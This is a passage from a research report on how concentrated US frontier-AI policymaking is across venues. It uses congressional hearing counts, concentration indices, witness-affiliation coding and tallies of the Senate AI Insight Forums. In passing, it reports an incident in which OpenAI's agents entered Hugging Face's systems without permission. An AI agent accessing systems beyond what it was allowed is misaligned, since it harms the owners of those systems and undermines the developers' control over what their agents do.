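- The June 2025 House Oversight hearing on government use of AI and the December 2025 House Science hearing on the Genesis Mission also belong on the list.
- Three hearings date from June to September 2026. Two were in the House, in the Homeland Security and House Administration committees, and one was in Senate Homeland Security.

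The count includes 36 hearings from late March 2025 to the end of September 2026, with thinner coverage after May 2026. The inclusion rule for frontier AI gives a narrow list of clear cases and a wide list that also includes borderline ones. These classifications rely mainly on the hearings' titles and published summaries.

| Committee | All AI | Frontier AI, narrow | Frontier AI, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
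| House Education and Workforce | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| House Energy and Commerce | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| House Science | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| House Oversight | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Senate Commerce | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| House Judiciary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Senate Judiciary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| House Homeland Security | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Senate Homeland Security | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| House Foreign Affairs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Senate Foreign Relations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
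| Five others, one hearing each | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **36** | **7** | **16** |

The narrow list includes two Homeland Security hearings from 2026, one in each chamber. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript of the House hearing on 4 June, which dealt with frontier models that can find and exploit software flaws. The Senate hearing, on 30 September, followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, without permission. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), the subcommittee's chair asked why developers shouldn't pay for damage their systems cause. A third Homeland Security hearing, held in the House in March 2026 on the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics, is only on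 the wide list.

House Education and Workforce held more AI hearings than any other committee, but none were on frontier AI. BGR Group's October 2025 guide to which committees handle AI doesn't list it. Lobbyists presumably paid more attention to which committees could write the rules for AI companies than to which were holding hearings.

**Why the two lists can disagree**

The broad list's concentration index rose from 0.12 in 2025 to 0.22 in 2026, mainly because House Education and Workforce held six of that year's 15 hearings, all in one series on jobs, training and schools. New committees also took up frontier AI. The two Judiciary committees and House Energy and Commerce held the five narrow-list hearings in 2025, and the Homeland Security committees held the two in 2026.

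Someone who looked only at the broad list would wrongly think that AI policy was closing. But if committees on banking, farming and veterans each held a hearing on how their sector uses AI, the broad list would make AI policy look much more open, even though no new committee had examined the developers.

**Short lists look concentrated**

The concentration index is higher for short lists, since seven hearings can never have an effective number above seven. A fairer comparison is the chance that two different hearings, picked at random from a list, came from the same committee. This equals the sum of n × (n − 1) across committees, divided by N × (N − 1), where n is a committee's number of hearings and N is the number on the whole list. On the narrow list, two committees have two hearings each, which gives (2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / (7 × 6) = 9.5 percent.

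| | All AI | Frontier AI, narrow | Frontier AI, wide | Climate, energy and environment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 36 | 7 | 16 | 180 |
| Committees | 16 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
| Concentration index | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.09–0.12 |
| Effective number | 9.8 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.5–10.7 |
| Entropy | 2.52 | 1.55 | 2.22 | 2.49–2.85 |
| Chance of same committee | 7.6% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 8.8–11.2% |

The narrow frontier list looks twice as concentrated as AI in general by its concentration index, but the chance that two hearings share a committee is only slightly higher than for AI in general. If the hearing on state laws were reclassified as borderline, that chance would fall to 6.7 percent, below the figure for all AI.

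**The climate baseline**

The last column is the baseline. EESI identified 128 House hearings and 52 Senate hearings on climate, energy and the environment in 2025, spread across 13 committees in each chamber. It gives exact figures only for the two most active committees in each chamber. In the House, Natural Resources held 44 hearings and Transportation and Infrastructure held 20, which leaves 64 among the other 11 committees. The ranges in the table cover every way of dividing the remaining House and Senate hearings that fits the published ranking.

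In the House alone, the effective number of committees is between 4.8 and 6.0 for the climate hearings and 5.9 for the 26 AI hearings. The largest committee held 34 percent of the climate hearings and 27 percent of the AI hearings. AI hearings are therefore about as spread out across committees as hearings on climate, an older subject that also touches many parts of government.

EESI also found that six of the 13 House committees didn't traditionally focus on climate or energy. The Judiciary Committee, for instance, examined how permits affect wildfire prevention. It is thus normal for unexpected committees to take up a broad subject, and this doesn't show that a monopoly is breaking down.

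The baseline is still imperfect, because a single technology, such as nuclear energy, would match the narrow list better than such a broad subject. Even so, the figures rule out a modern equivalent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, at least in public hearings.

**Committees or subcommittees**

Counting subcommittees separately would make AI policy look more open. For example, the seven House Education and Workforce hearings came from the full committee and four subcommittees. Baumgartner and Jones counted both levels, so both should be counted in a direct comparison with their nuclear series. Counting whole committees is better for comparison with EESI's figures and avoids treating one chair's series of hearings as the work of several independent bodies.

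### Venues outside Congress

A count limited to Congress leaves out state legislatures, which have passed most of the AI laws in the United States. According to Stanford HAI, they passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. Its state-by-state figures for 2016 to 2025 add up to 416 laws in 48 states. California passed 62, or 15 percent. The concentration index is 0.05 and the effective number of states is about 21, so AI lawmaking is much less concentrated among the states than hearings are among congressional committees.

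Those totals include any law whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Many of these laws regulate particular uses, such as mental health chatbots. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few aimed at frontier developers. State counts therefore also depend on whether the list is broad or narrow.

States count as separate venues only if they make their own decisions. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, which found no sign that states were copying one another. But Parinandi thought that large technology companies had led the push for laws promoting economic development, while consumer groups had led the push for protective ones. Fifty legislatures could therefore act independently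 of each other and still hear from the same few companies. The study period ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so the pattern may have changed since.

Activity among federal agencies is more concentrated. Stanford HAI counted 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, including executive orders, and 28 of them came from the Executive Office of the President. That share puts the effective number below 4.3, no matter how the other 30 regulations were divided. A president can also reverse the direction of this work, as happened in early 2025.

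Courts can act without a legislative majority. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face incident. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. One case against one company is a small venue, but a judge could order OpenAI to change its conduct, which a congressional subcommittee cannot do on its own.

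The European Commission enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the models' providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American developers that sell in Europe have to comply, so even a study that focuses on who governs frontier AI in the United States should include the Commission.

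Local bodies are also active on AI policy. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Face Tough Questions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) covers a hearing on 5 October at which New York City lawmakers questioned the three companies and former AI researchers warned that the technology could outpace human control.

Some activity leaves no hearing record. In September 2026, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information about the Hugging Face incident (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) described plans for a closed briefing that month with AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. Letters and briefings should go on a separate list because they show interest in the issue but are not decisions.

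### Weighting venues by their power to bind

Counting every venue equally gives a city hearing the same weight as a regulator that can impose fines. One alternative is to weight each venue by what it can make frontier developers do. For example, a venue that can only ask questions and draw attention could get a weight of 1. One that can draft laws, direct agencies or bind a single company could get 3, and one that can impose rules on all developers in its territory could get 9.

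| Venue | Activity in 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| New York City lawmakers | Questioned three developers | 1 |
| House Homeland Security subcommittee | Held a hearing on frontier models | 1 |
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Held a hearing on attacks by AI agents | 1 |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Negotiated over AI legislation | 3 |
| California court | Received a lawsuit against OpenAI | 3 |
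| White House | Ordered a voluntary scheme for early access to models | 3 |
| California legislature | Had a frontier AI law in force | 9 |
| European Commission | Gained power to fine model providers | 9 |

The effective number is 8 with equal weights, 4.7 with the weights in the table, and 2.7 with weights of 1, 10 and 100. The result depends heavily on how steeply the weights rise, and no fact about the venues can determine how steep the rise should be.

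Researchers who publish a weighted count should also publish one that gives every venue equal weight. Separate totals for venues that can question developers, those that can draft rules and those that can impose them are better still, because readers can check each classification without accepting a weighting scale.

The Senate Commerce and House Science committees are both active on AI policy, but neither would stand out in a count of frontier hearings. Senate Commerce held none of the seven hearings on the narrow list. Yet Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported in September that bipartisan talks in that committee could soon advance, with OpenAI as the most supportive company. House Science held only three of the 36 AI hearings, but it approved ten AI bills on a single day in June 2026, according to Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial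 Intelligence Bills* (2026).

### Many weak venues and one decisive one

Suppose ten bodies hold hearings on frontier AI, but only one can decide whether a company may release a model. Critics could testify regularly before the other nine without affecting any release. Counting all ten equally gives an effective number of 10. If the deciding body has 90 percent of the power and the other nine share the rest, the weighted number is 1.2.

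Federal law can override state law, which is why Minnesota lost its case over the Monticello nuclear plant. A single act of Congress could therefore remove dozens of state legislatures from AI policy while the number of hearings stayed the same.

The White House has been trying to narrow the states' role. Stanford HAI describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' restraint in regulating AI. The order doesn't repeal any state law, so its effect depends on judges, Congress and how much states need the money.

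It is also possible that no public body is decisive and developers decide by default. The executive order of June 2026 directed three departments to design a scheme giving the government early access to frontier models, but according to Hendrix's transcript, taking part would be voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the September hearing on AI agents, according to the subcommittee's chair. Both episodes add to a count of venues, even though companies could choose whether to take part.

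Cybersecurity is a close precedent. Lewallen (2021), in *Emerging technologies and problem definition uncertainty*, found that new technology allowed more government bodies to claim a part in US cybersecurity policy. Uncertainty over who was responsible encouraged Congress to rely on existing rules, and the resulting piecemeal approach can benefit the regulated industries. Companies may also gain by moving an issue to a friendlier group of specialists and officials, a tactic called subsystem shopping. Industry can therefore have strong influence even when the venue count is high, especially if the same companies supply the witnesses in each venue.

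## Classifying witnesses by affiliation

Researchers sort witnesses by affiliation and compare each group's share with a baseline to find out whether the same few companies supply the witnesses in every venue. Most witnesses are easy to classify, but a few are hard, such as a professor with company ties or an engineer who has just left a developer. On a short witness list, the way these few are classified can change the result completely.

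### The largest set of classified witnesses

For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), the political scientists Ban, Park and You collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted the affiliations into 18 types. The right-hand column below shows each type's share of witnesses, recalculated without federal officials and witnesses from Congress itself.

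| Type | All witnesses | Without federal officials and Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation | 8.9% | 13.6% |
| Trade association | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| Agriculture | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Federal official | 25.0% | – |
| Congress and its agencies | 9.8% | – |
| State and local government | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Membership association | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Think tank or university | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Non-profit | 7.5% | 11.5% |
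| Citizen without an organisation | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Labour union | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Seven other types | 7.2% | 11.1% |

Ban and colleagues built a list of 1,063,223 organisations from lobbying disclosures, records of political donors' employers, a directory of Washington representatives, and lists of federal agencies and foreign governments. They gave each organisation a type, matched the list to the witnesses by computer and corrected the results by hand.

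The record gave only a name for 23,519 witnesses, or 3.1 percent. The researchers found no pattern by year or committee, so the missing affiliations probably don't distort the shares much.

Classifying federal officials took extra work because hearing records may name a small office, or only its initials. Ban, Park and You traced each office to its parent agency for a later paper, *Bureaucrats in Congress*. Anyone coding AI hearings should do the same, so that a witness from the National Institute of Standards and Technology counts under the Department of Commerce.

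*Who Testifies in Congress?* (Ban, Park and You, 2024) describes a slightly different version of the dataset, with 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 hearings from 1961 to 2018 and the same 18 types. Anyone who calculates a baseline should state which version they used.

A witness's type does not reveal their opinion. Ban and colleagues decided against using affiliation as a proxy for ideology because organisations of the same type vary widely in their views. For example, according to Akin Gump, the Republicans' witnesses at the September 2025 House hearing on state AI laws came from two think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Stimson Center, and from the University of Texas, and all three argued that federal law should override state rules. All three would count as "think tank or university". A growing share of researchers among witnesses is therefore not evidence that critics are gaining influence.

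### Why committees invite different witnesses

Ban and colleagues studied what changes the mix of witnesses at House hearings. They found that hearings on a specific bill had more witnesses, and more varied ones, than hearings without a bill. They measured variety as one minus the concentration index of the 18 witness types.

Trade associations, unions and membership associations made up a larger share of witnesses at hearings on a bill, while corporations, researchers and federal officials made up a larger share at hearings without one. The researchers who compared these hearings suggest that a committee exploring a subject wants technical information, while a committee with a bill wants to know who will be affected and whether the bill can pass. An exploratory AI hearing would therefore tend to feature more companies and professors, and fewer unions, even if nobody were trying to keep unions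 out.

Party control also affects the mix of witnesses. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by two. The drop in officials was concentrated in hearings on the president's priorities. Democratic majorities invited more unions and fewer trade associations.

Congress's own resources also affect the witness list. In 1995 the new Republican majority cut committee staff and closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science and technology. The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee had relied on the office most. Their share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then fell by at least 24 percent compared with other committees. They may no longer have had the staff to find outside experts who could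 replace the lost advice.

Two committees are weak evidence, and the staff cuts happened at the same time. Still, the episode suggests that an AI witness list could be narrow without anyone intending it. Overworked staff may invite people they have already heard of, many of whom run AI companies. This could have the same effect on who takes part as deliberate exclusion, but it would need a different remedy.

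### The baseline

Corporations (8.85 percent), trade associations (6.48 percent) and agriculture (1.64 percent) together made up 16.97 percent of all witnesses. Federal officials and congressional witnesses made up 34.79 percent. Excluding federal and congressional witnesses raises the business share to about 26 percent (16.97 / 65.21).

The 26 percent figure is a better baseline for most studies of AI hearings. Federal officials often testify because a committee oversees their agency, so counting them is of little use for measuring which outside interests the committee wants to hear. The six Senate hearings analysed below had no federal witnesses, so comparing them with the 17 percent figure would exaggerate the role of business. When the witness list for an AI hearing includes federal officials, researchers should remove them from both the list and the baseline.

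Even 26 percent is a rough standard. The dataset averages about ten witnesses per hearing, compared with 3.5 at the six Senate hearings, because committees in the 1970s called far more people than they do now. Congress heard about five times as many witnesses at the peak in the late 1970s as in recent years, so the 26 percent mostly reflects an older Congress. Affiliations also vary by committee. For example, business witnesses are more common at House Energy and Commerce, while federal officials dominate at Armed Services.

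Ban and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could calculate a closer baseline using only hearings without a bill from the same committee and the most recent decade. That would be worth doing before making any strong claim.

### A coding scheme for AI hearings

Some of the 18 types are too coarse for frontier AI. "Corporation" groups OpenAI with a magazine publisher, and "think tank or university" combines two kinds of organisation that often have different sources of funding. The following scheme splits those types, but coders can recombine them for comparison with the baseline.

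| Type for AI hearings | Original type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Corporation | OpenAI |
| Other technology company | Corporation | NVIDIA |
| Technology trade association | Trade association | BSA, which represents software companies |
| Other business | Corporation, trade association or agriculture | Condé Nast |
| University | Think tank or university | University of California, Berkeley |
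| Think tank | Think tank or university | R Street Institute |
| Non-profit, union or membership group | Coded separately under all three | AFL-CIO |
| Public official | Federal, congressional, or state and local | New Hampshire's secretary of state |
| No current organisation | Citizen | A former employee speaking independently |

For each witness, the coder records:

- the affiliation printed on the committee's witness list;
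- the witness's employer on the day of the hearing;
- whether the witness spoke for that employer;
- past jobs and board seats at technology companies; and
- any documented funding from those companies.

A witness's current employer determines their type. The other details stay in their own columns so readers can apply a different rule without starting again. As with choosing the hearings, two people should code the list separately and calculate Cohen's kappa.

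Trade associations need their own category because a count of companies can miss the industry's presence. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists four witnesses at a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI transparency: a dean from Carnegie Mellon University, the director of the non-profit WITNESS, and executives from two trade associations, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council. None of the four worked for a technology company, but both associations have technology companies as members.

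### Recoding the "Oversight of AI" hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analysed all six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held under the title "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. The paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, with an affiliation and a broad category for each.

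Leach writes in the paper's abstract that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Whether they do depends on who counts as industry. Each row in the table below includes everyone from the previous row and adds more people.

| Rule | Witnesses added | Total | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leach's category is technology industry only | Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Smith (Microsoft), Dally (NVIDIA), Montgomery (IBM), Ahmed (Resemble AI), Colman (Reality Defender), Gupta (Deep Media) | 8 | 38% |
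| All current technology employees | Mitchell (Hugging Face) | 9 | 43% |
| Academics with company ties | Marcus, Bengio | 11 | 52% |
| Former staff and board members | Saunders, Toner, Harris | 14 | 67% |
| Media companies and associations | Coffey, LeGeyt, Lynch | 17 | 81% |

The industry share more than doubles between the first rule and the last. Only four witnesses count as non-industry under every rule: three professors (Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog and Jeff Jarvis) and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

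**Current employees**

The counts of eight and nine differ because of Margaret Mitchell. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page lists Mitchell only as a former research scientist at Google AI. But Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, describes joining the AI company Hugging Face as its chief ethics scientist. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, also gives that as Mitchell's current job.

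A coder who relied on the witness list would miss this. But Mitchell testified as a researcher with over ten years in the industry and did not claim to represent Hugging Face. Nine is the better count of employees, though eight is defensible if the count includes only people who spoke for a technology company.

**Academics with company ties**

Leach places Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio in both academia and the technology industry. For Bengio, Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) lists only his posts at the Quebec research institute Mila and the Université de Montréal. A coder who counts industry ties needs a rule about which ones qualify, such as a paid role or shares within the past three years. Without one, the classification depends on how much the coder knows about each professor.

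**Former staff**

This group is the hardest to classify. Leach labels both William Saunders and Helen Toner as formerly in the technology industry, although Saunders had been on OpenAI's technical staff and Toner had sat on its non-profit board but was never an employee. The appendix describes David Evan Harris as an academic formerly in civil society, but a news report, *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety, transparency*, identifies Harris as a former member of Meta's responsible AI team. With Leach's labels alone, the fourth total would be 13.

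Classifying Harris and Mitchell as industry representatives would misdescribe their testimony. Harris told senators that lobbyists try to kill or weaken every AI bill while chief executives publicly call for regulation. Mitchell wrote that promotions and raises at Google rewarded employees for launching products, and she asked for mandatory documentation and stronger whistleblower protections.

But leaving former staff out entirely would also hide part of the suspected monopoly, which includes technical specialists who work for the developers or used to. Critics with that background are still part of a small professional world. It's best to report former staff separately. Nine witnesses worked for technology companies, and another three had left one or served on its board.

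**Media companies**

The chief executives of Condé Nast, the News Media Alliance and the National Association of Broadcasters represented businesses outside the technology industry. Publishers and AI developers have argued over payment for training data, so combining the two groups to get 81 percent would make opponents look like allies. The three executives still belong in a count of business witnesses, which is what the baseline measures.

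**Ten of sixteen**

In the body of the paper, Leach writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but the methods section and the appendix both give a total of 21 people. The smaller total can't come from counting only some of the hearings, because no combination of the six panels adds up to 16. It may be left over from an earlier count.

Ten of 16 is 62.5 percent, close to the 62 percent (13 of 21) whom Leach's appendix connects with the technology industry in any way, past or present. A reader who took the sentence to mean current industry representatives would overestimate their share by almost 20 points.

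**Frontier developers**

Only two of the 21 witnesses (10 percent), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, came from companies that clearly count as frontier developers. Including Microsoft raises the share to 14 percent. Three of the nine technology employees came from small companies and testified at the deepfakes hearing, which the selection rule for frontier AI would exclude. Without that hearing, technology companies supplied six of 17 witnesses, or 35 percent. The industry had a prominent place in the hearings, but frontier developers made up a much smaller share of witnesses than the label "technology industry" suggests.

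### Comparing the hearings with the baseline

The baseline covers businesses of every kind, so the AI figure must too. Under the current-employer rule, the six hearings had 12 business witnesses, nine from technology companies and three from the media. Harris counts as a non-profit witness because the committee listed the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy first. The next table compares the number of each type among the 21 witnesses with the number expected from the baseline.

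| Type | Expected among 21 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 5.5 | 12 |
| Think tank or university | 2.7 | 6 |
| State and local government | 3.4 | 1 |
| Membership association | 3.0 | 0 |
| Non-profit | 2.4 | 1 |
| Labour union | 0.7 | 0 |
| All others | 3.2 | 1 |

Business supplied 57 percent of the witnesses, more than twice the baseline of 26 percent. This share depends on how a coder classifies former employees. Matching by organisation name, for example, might put both Mitchell and Saunders under "corporation", because the witness list names Google and OpenAI. That would raise the share to 62 percent. Counting neither as business would lower it to 52 percent, still twice the baseline.

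Researchers were also more than twice as common as expected. Business and researchers took 18 of the 21 places. This fits the idea of a discussion between companies and experts, although hearings without a bill usually have more witnesses from these two groups.

The absence of unions is little evidence of a narrow witness list, because if every witness were an independent draw from the baseline, 21 witnesses would include no union representative about 47 percent of the time. The same calculation gives only about a 4 percent chance of having no membership associations, such as groups for veterans or retired people. Their absence is better evidence of a narrow list, even considering that committees invite them more often once there is a bill.

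### Uncertainty in small panels

A share based on 21 people looks precise when written as 38 percent, but a single reclassified witness moves it by almost five points. A standard way to express uncertainty about a share p among n witnesses is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small numbers. With z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

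With 8 industry witnesses out of 21, p is 0.381 and the formula gives 0.399 ± 0.192, or roughly 21 to 59 percent. Counting Mitchell as a ninth industry witness changes the range to 24–63 percent.

Whether such a range is meaningful depends on the question. *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, described the September 2024 hearing as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. The 21 witnesses are therefore everyone who had testified at its AI hearings by then. If the question is what share of them came from technology companies, there is no sampling error, so the only uncertainty comes from the coding.

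The range is relevant when someone uses the six hearings to draw conclusions about other committees, or about whom this subcommittee tends to invite. Even then it is only a guide, because it assumes that staff chose each witness independently, when in practice they build panels around a subject. Three of the four witnesses at the deepfakes hearing came from technology companies, compared with none of the four at the journalism hearing. The evidence is therefore closer to six independent observations, one per hearing, than to 21.

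A simple check is to recalculate the technology share with each hearing dropped in turn. Under the current-employer rule, the share ranges from 35 percent without the deepfakes hearing to 53 percent without the journalism hearing. Technology companies supply a large minority of the witnesses in every case except when the journalism hearing is dropped, which gives them a bare majority, so none of these results supports the claim that they overwhelmingly dominated.

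More hearings would narrow the range. With about 90 witnesses, it would be roughly ten percentage points either side, but the frontier hearings in any one year have far fewer witnesses.

### What Leach found in the testimony

Most of Leach's paper concerns the way witnesses and senators talked about AI. Leach worked through 15 hours of testimony, marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. Three ideas came up repeatedly among industry witnesses and senators:

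- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- Its development is inevitable, so trying to stop or pause it is pointless.
- American companies are building AI that serves American values, and heavy regulation would help China.

Leach argues that industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators adopted them, often dropping the original qualifications. At the first hearing, for instance, Altman said that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. This may be important evidence, because ideas that spread this way could become a monopoly's policy image.

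However, the order of some examples doesn't support the argument. Leach quotes William Dally of NVIDIA saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised his worry about AI that reinforces Chinese Communist values at the first hearing, before either Dally or Rijul Gupta of Deep Media testified. The senators shared these views with the witnesses, but they may have picked them up from other industry figures or held them already.

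The method also made industry-friendly ideas easier to find, because Leach looked for shared understandings that relied on familiar visions of technological progress or on the industry's account of the public interest. The paper reports no count of how often each theme appeared, no second coder and no comparable analysis of statements about harm or the need for strict rules. It therefore can't show that the three themes dominated the hearings.

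Leach also assumes that AI models copy patterns rather than learn, and that companies' claims about future benefits are mostly hype. Progress since 2023 has made that view harder to defend. Someone who expected large benefits could read many of the same passages as reasonable forecasts. One of the boldest came from Russell, whom Leach classifies as an academic, and who valued success at $14 quadrillion or more. An optimistic statement is therefore poor evidence that a witness represents the industry, so researchers have to determine affiliation from employment records.

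### Funding ties and disclosure forms

A witness can work for a university or think tank that depends on money from an AI company. Disclosure forms list some financial ties, but usually not this kind.

House witnesses who aren't government officials must follow the "Truth in Testimony" rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), they must provide:

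- a CV;
- details of federal grants and contracts related to the hearing's subject over the past 36 months;
- details of related payments, grants and contracts from foreign governments over the same period; and
- any current role as a director, officer, adviser or similar for an organisation with an interest in the subject.

The financial disclosures also cover any organisation the witness represents. Committees should publish the documents no later than a day after the testimony.

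The rule's history explains its gaps. The House adopted it in 1997 as part of a conservative-led effort to identify witnesses who depended on federal funds, according to The New Republic. It extended the rule to foreign money in 2015, after a newspaper investigation found that foreign governments and related donors had given at least $92 million to 28 American think tanks over four years. The House added director and adviser roles in January 2021, according to The American Prospect.

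None of these changes requires a think tank to disclose a donation from an American AI company. A professor would have to report a current advisory role at such a company but not a past seat on its board. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a government watchdog's review of forms from three House committees, concluded that even the foreign disclosure rule misses some potential conflicts of interest.

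The forms are still useful for coding affiliation. Witnesses before the U.S. House of Representatives state on its *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* whether they represent themselves or an organisation, which would settle a case like Mitchell's. Their CVs should also reveal past jobs that a witness list leaves out, such as Harris's at Meta. Neither helps with the "Oversight of AI" hearings, because the Senate had no equivalent rule when The New Republic wrote about the subject in 2021.

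A coder has to check annual reports, donor lists and the acknowledgements in research papers for other funding. The coding should distinguish between a documented tie, no tie found after a search, and no search. Combining the last two would make secretive organisations look independent.

Funding should not change a witness's type. Many large universities accept research money from technology companies, and a rule that counted any payment would classify most of their computer scientists as industry witnesses. The amount of funding, its share of the organisation's budget, and whether it paid for the work the witness came to discuss all matter.

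## Who spoke at the Senate AI forums and at later hearings

In autumn 2023 four senators held nine closed meetings on AI, called the AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, hosted them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings weren't enough for a subject changing this fast. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is the news site Tech Policy Press's running record of who attended.

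The Senate AI Working Group's final report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes three categories of participants the hosts wanted at each forum: companies that build or use AI, suppliers of hardware and software, and people from academia and civil society, including unions and civil rights groups. Two of the three categories consist of companies, so the hosts planned for a large business share.

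### The nine forums

The table classifies people by current employer, as with the "Oversight of AI" hearings. "Business" includes trade associations, investors, law firms and consultancies. Think tanks share a column with non-profits and membership groups because many of them both publish research and campaign. The table counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as frontier developers. The names for the second to ninth forums come from Miller, and those for the first come from news accounts, which CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, also used for its list.

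| Forum | Attendees | Business | Frontier developers (part of business) | Universities | Think tanks and non-profits | Unions | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening forum | 22 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
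| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8. Extreme risk | 17 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. National security | 21 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **165** | **70** | **9** | **20** | **53** | **16** | **6** |

Business filled 42 percent of the places, above the baseline of 26 percent for congressional witnesses. But unions filled 10 percent, nearly three times their baseline of 3.5 percent. Five of the 16 union places were at the workforce forum, and without it the union share is 7 percent, still twice the baseline.

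Frontier developers had 5 percent of the places, or 8 percent with Microsoft, which sent four people.

Miller's own totals are close to these. After six forums, Miller counted 44 industry attendees out of 108, compared with 42 in the table. After seven, Miller counted 13 people from unions out of 127, compared with 14 here. The extra person here is probably Amanda Ballantyne, who directed the AFL-CIO's technology institute rather than a union.

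**The opening forum**

Miller says around 60 percent of those at the first forum were well-known technology figures. That presumably includes Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executives of Microsoft and Google. The table counts both under the non-profit organisations they led in 2023.

More than 65 senators came to the first forum, which had by far the largest audience. Only two senators joined the four hosts at the eighth, on extreme risk. Four of the nine places held by frontier developers were at the first forum, and chief executives filled three of those four. A count that treats every place as equal does not reflect this difference in audience.

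**The forums closest to frontier AI**

The forums that most clearly meet the inclusion rule for frontier AI are the seventh, which covered transparency and training data, and the eighth. Together they had 36 attendees, including 17 from business, four from unions and two from frontier developers.

Seven of the 17 people at the forum on extreme risk were investors or came from companies. Two were investors, one represented OpenAI and one represented Anthropic. The other three came from a robot maker, a voice security company and a biosecurity consultancy. The four academics included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent in warning about the dangers of advanced AI.

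**National security**

Miller called the ninth forum perhaps the least balanced of all. Eleven of its 21 attendees came from business, mostly defence and technology companies. Four of the six places the table lists for think tanks and non-profits went to think tanks that work on security and competition with China, so the forum was less varied than the table suggests. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice were the only civil liberties groups, and the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers was the only union. Its president, Matthew Biggs, told Miller that he objected when companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI" with public money.

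### Seven hearings from 2025 and 2026

The next set is seven public hearings, four from the narrow list of frontier AI hearings and three borderline cases. It is not a random sample, and it leaves out three hearings on the narrow list, which were about competition, copyright and chatbots.

- **Senate Commerce, 8 May 2025.** The subject was winning the AI race. All four witnesses were executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave.
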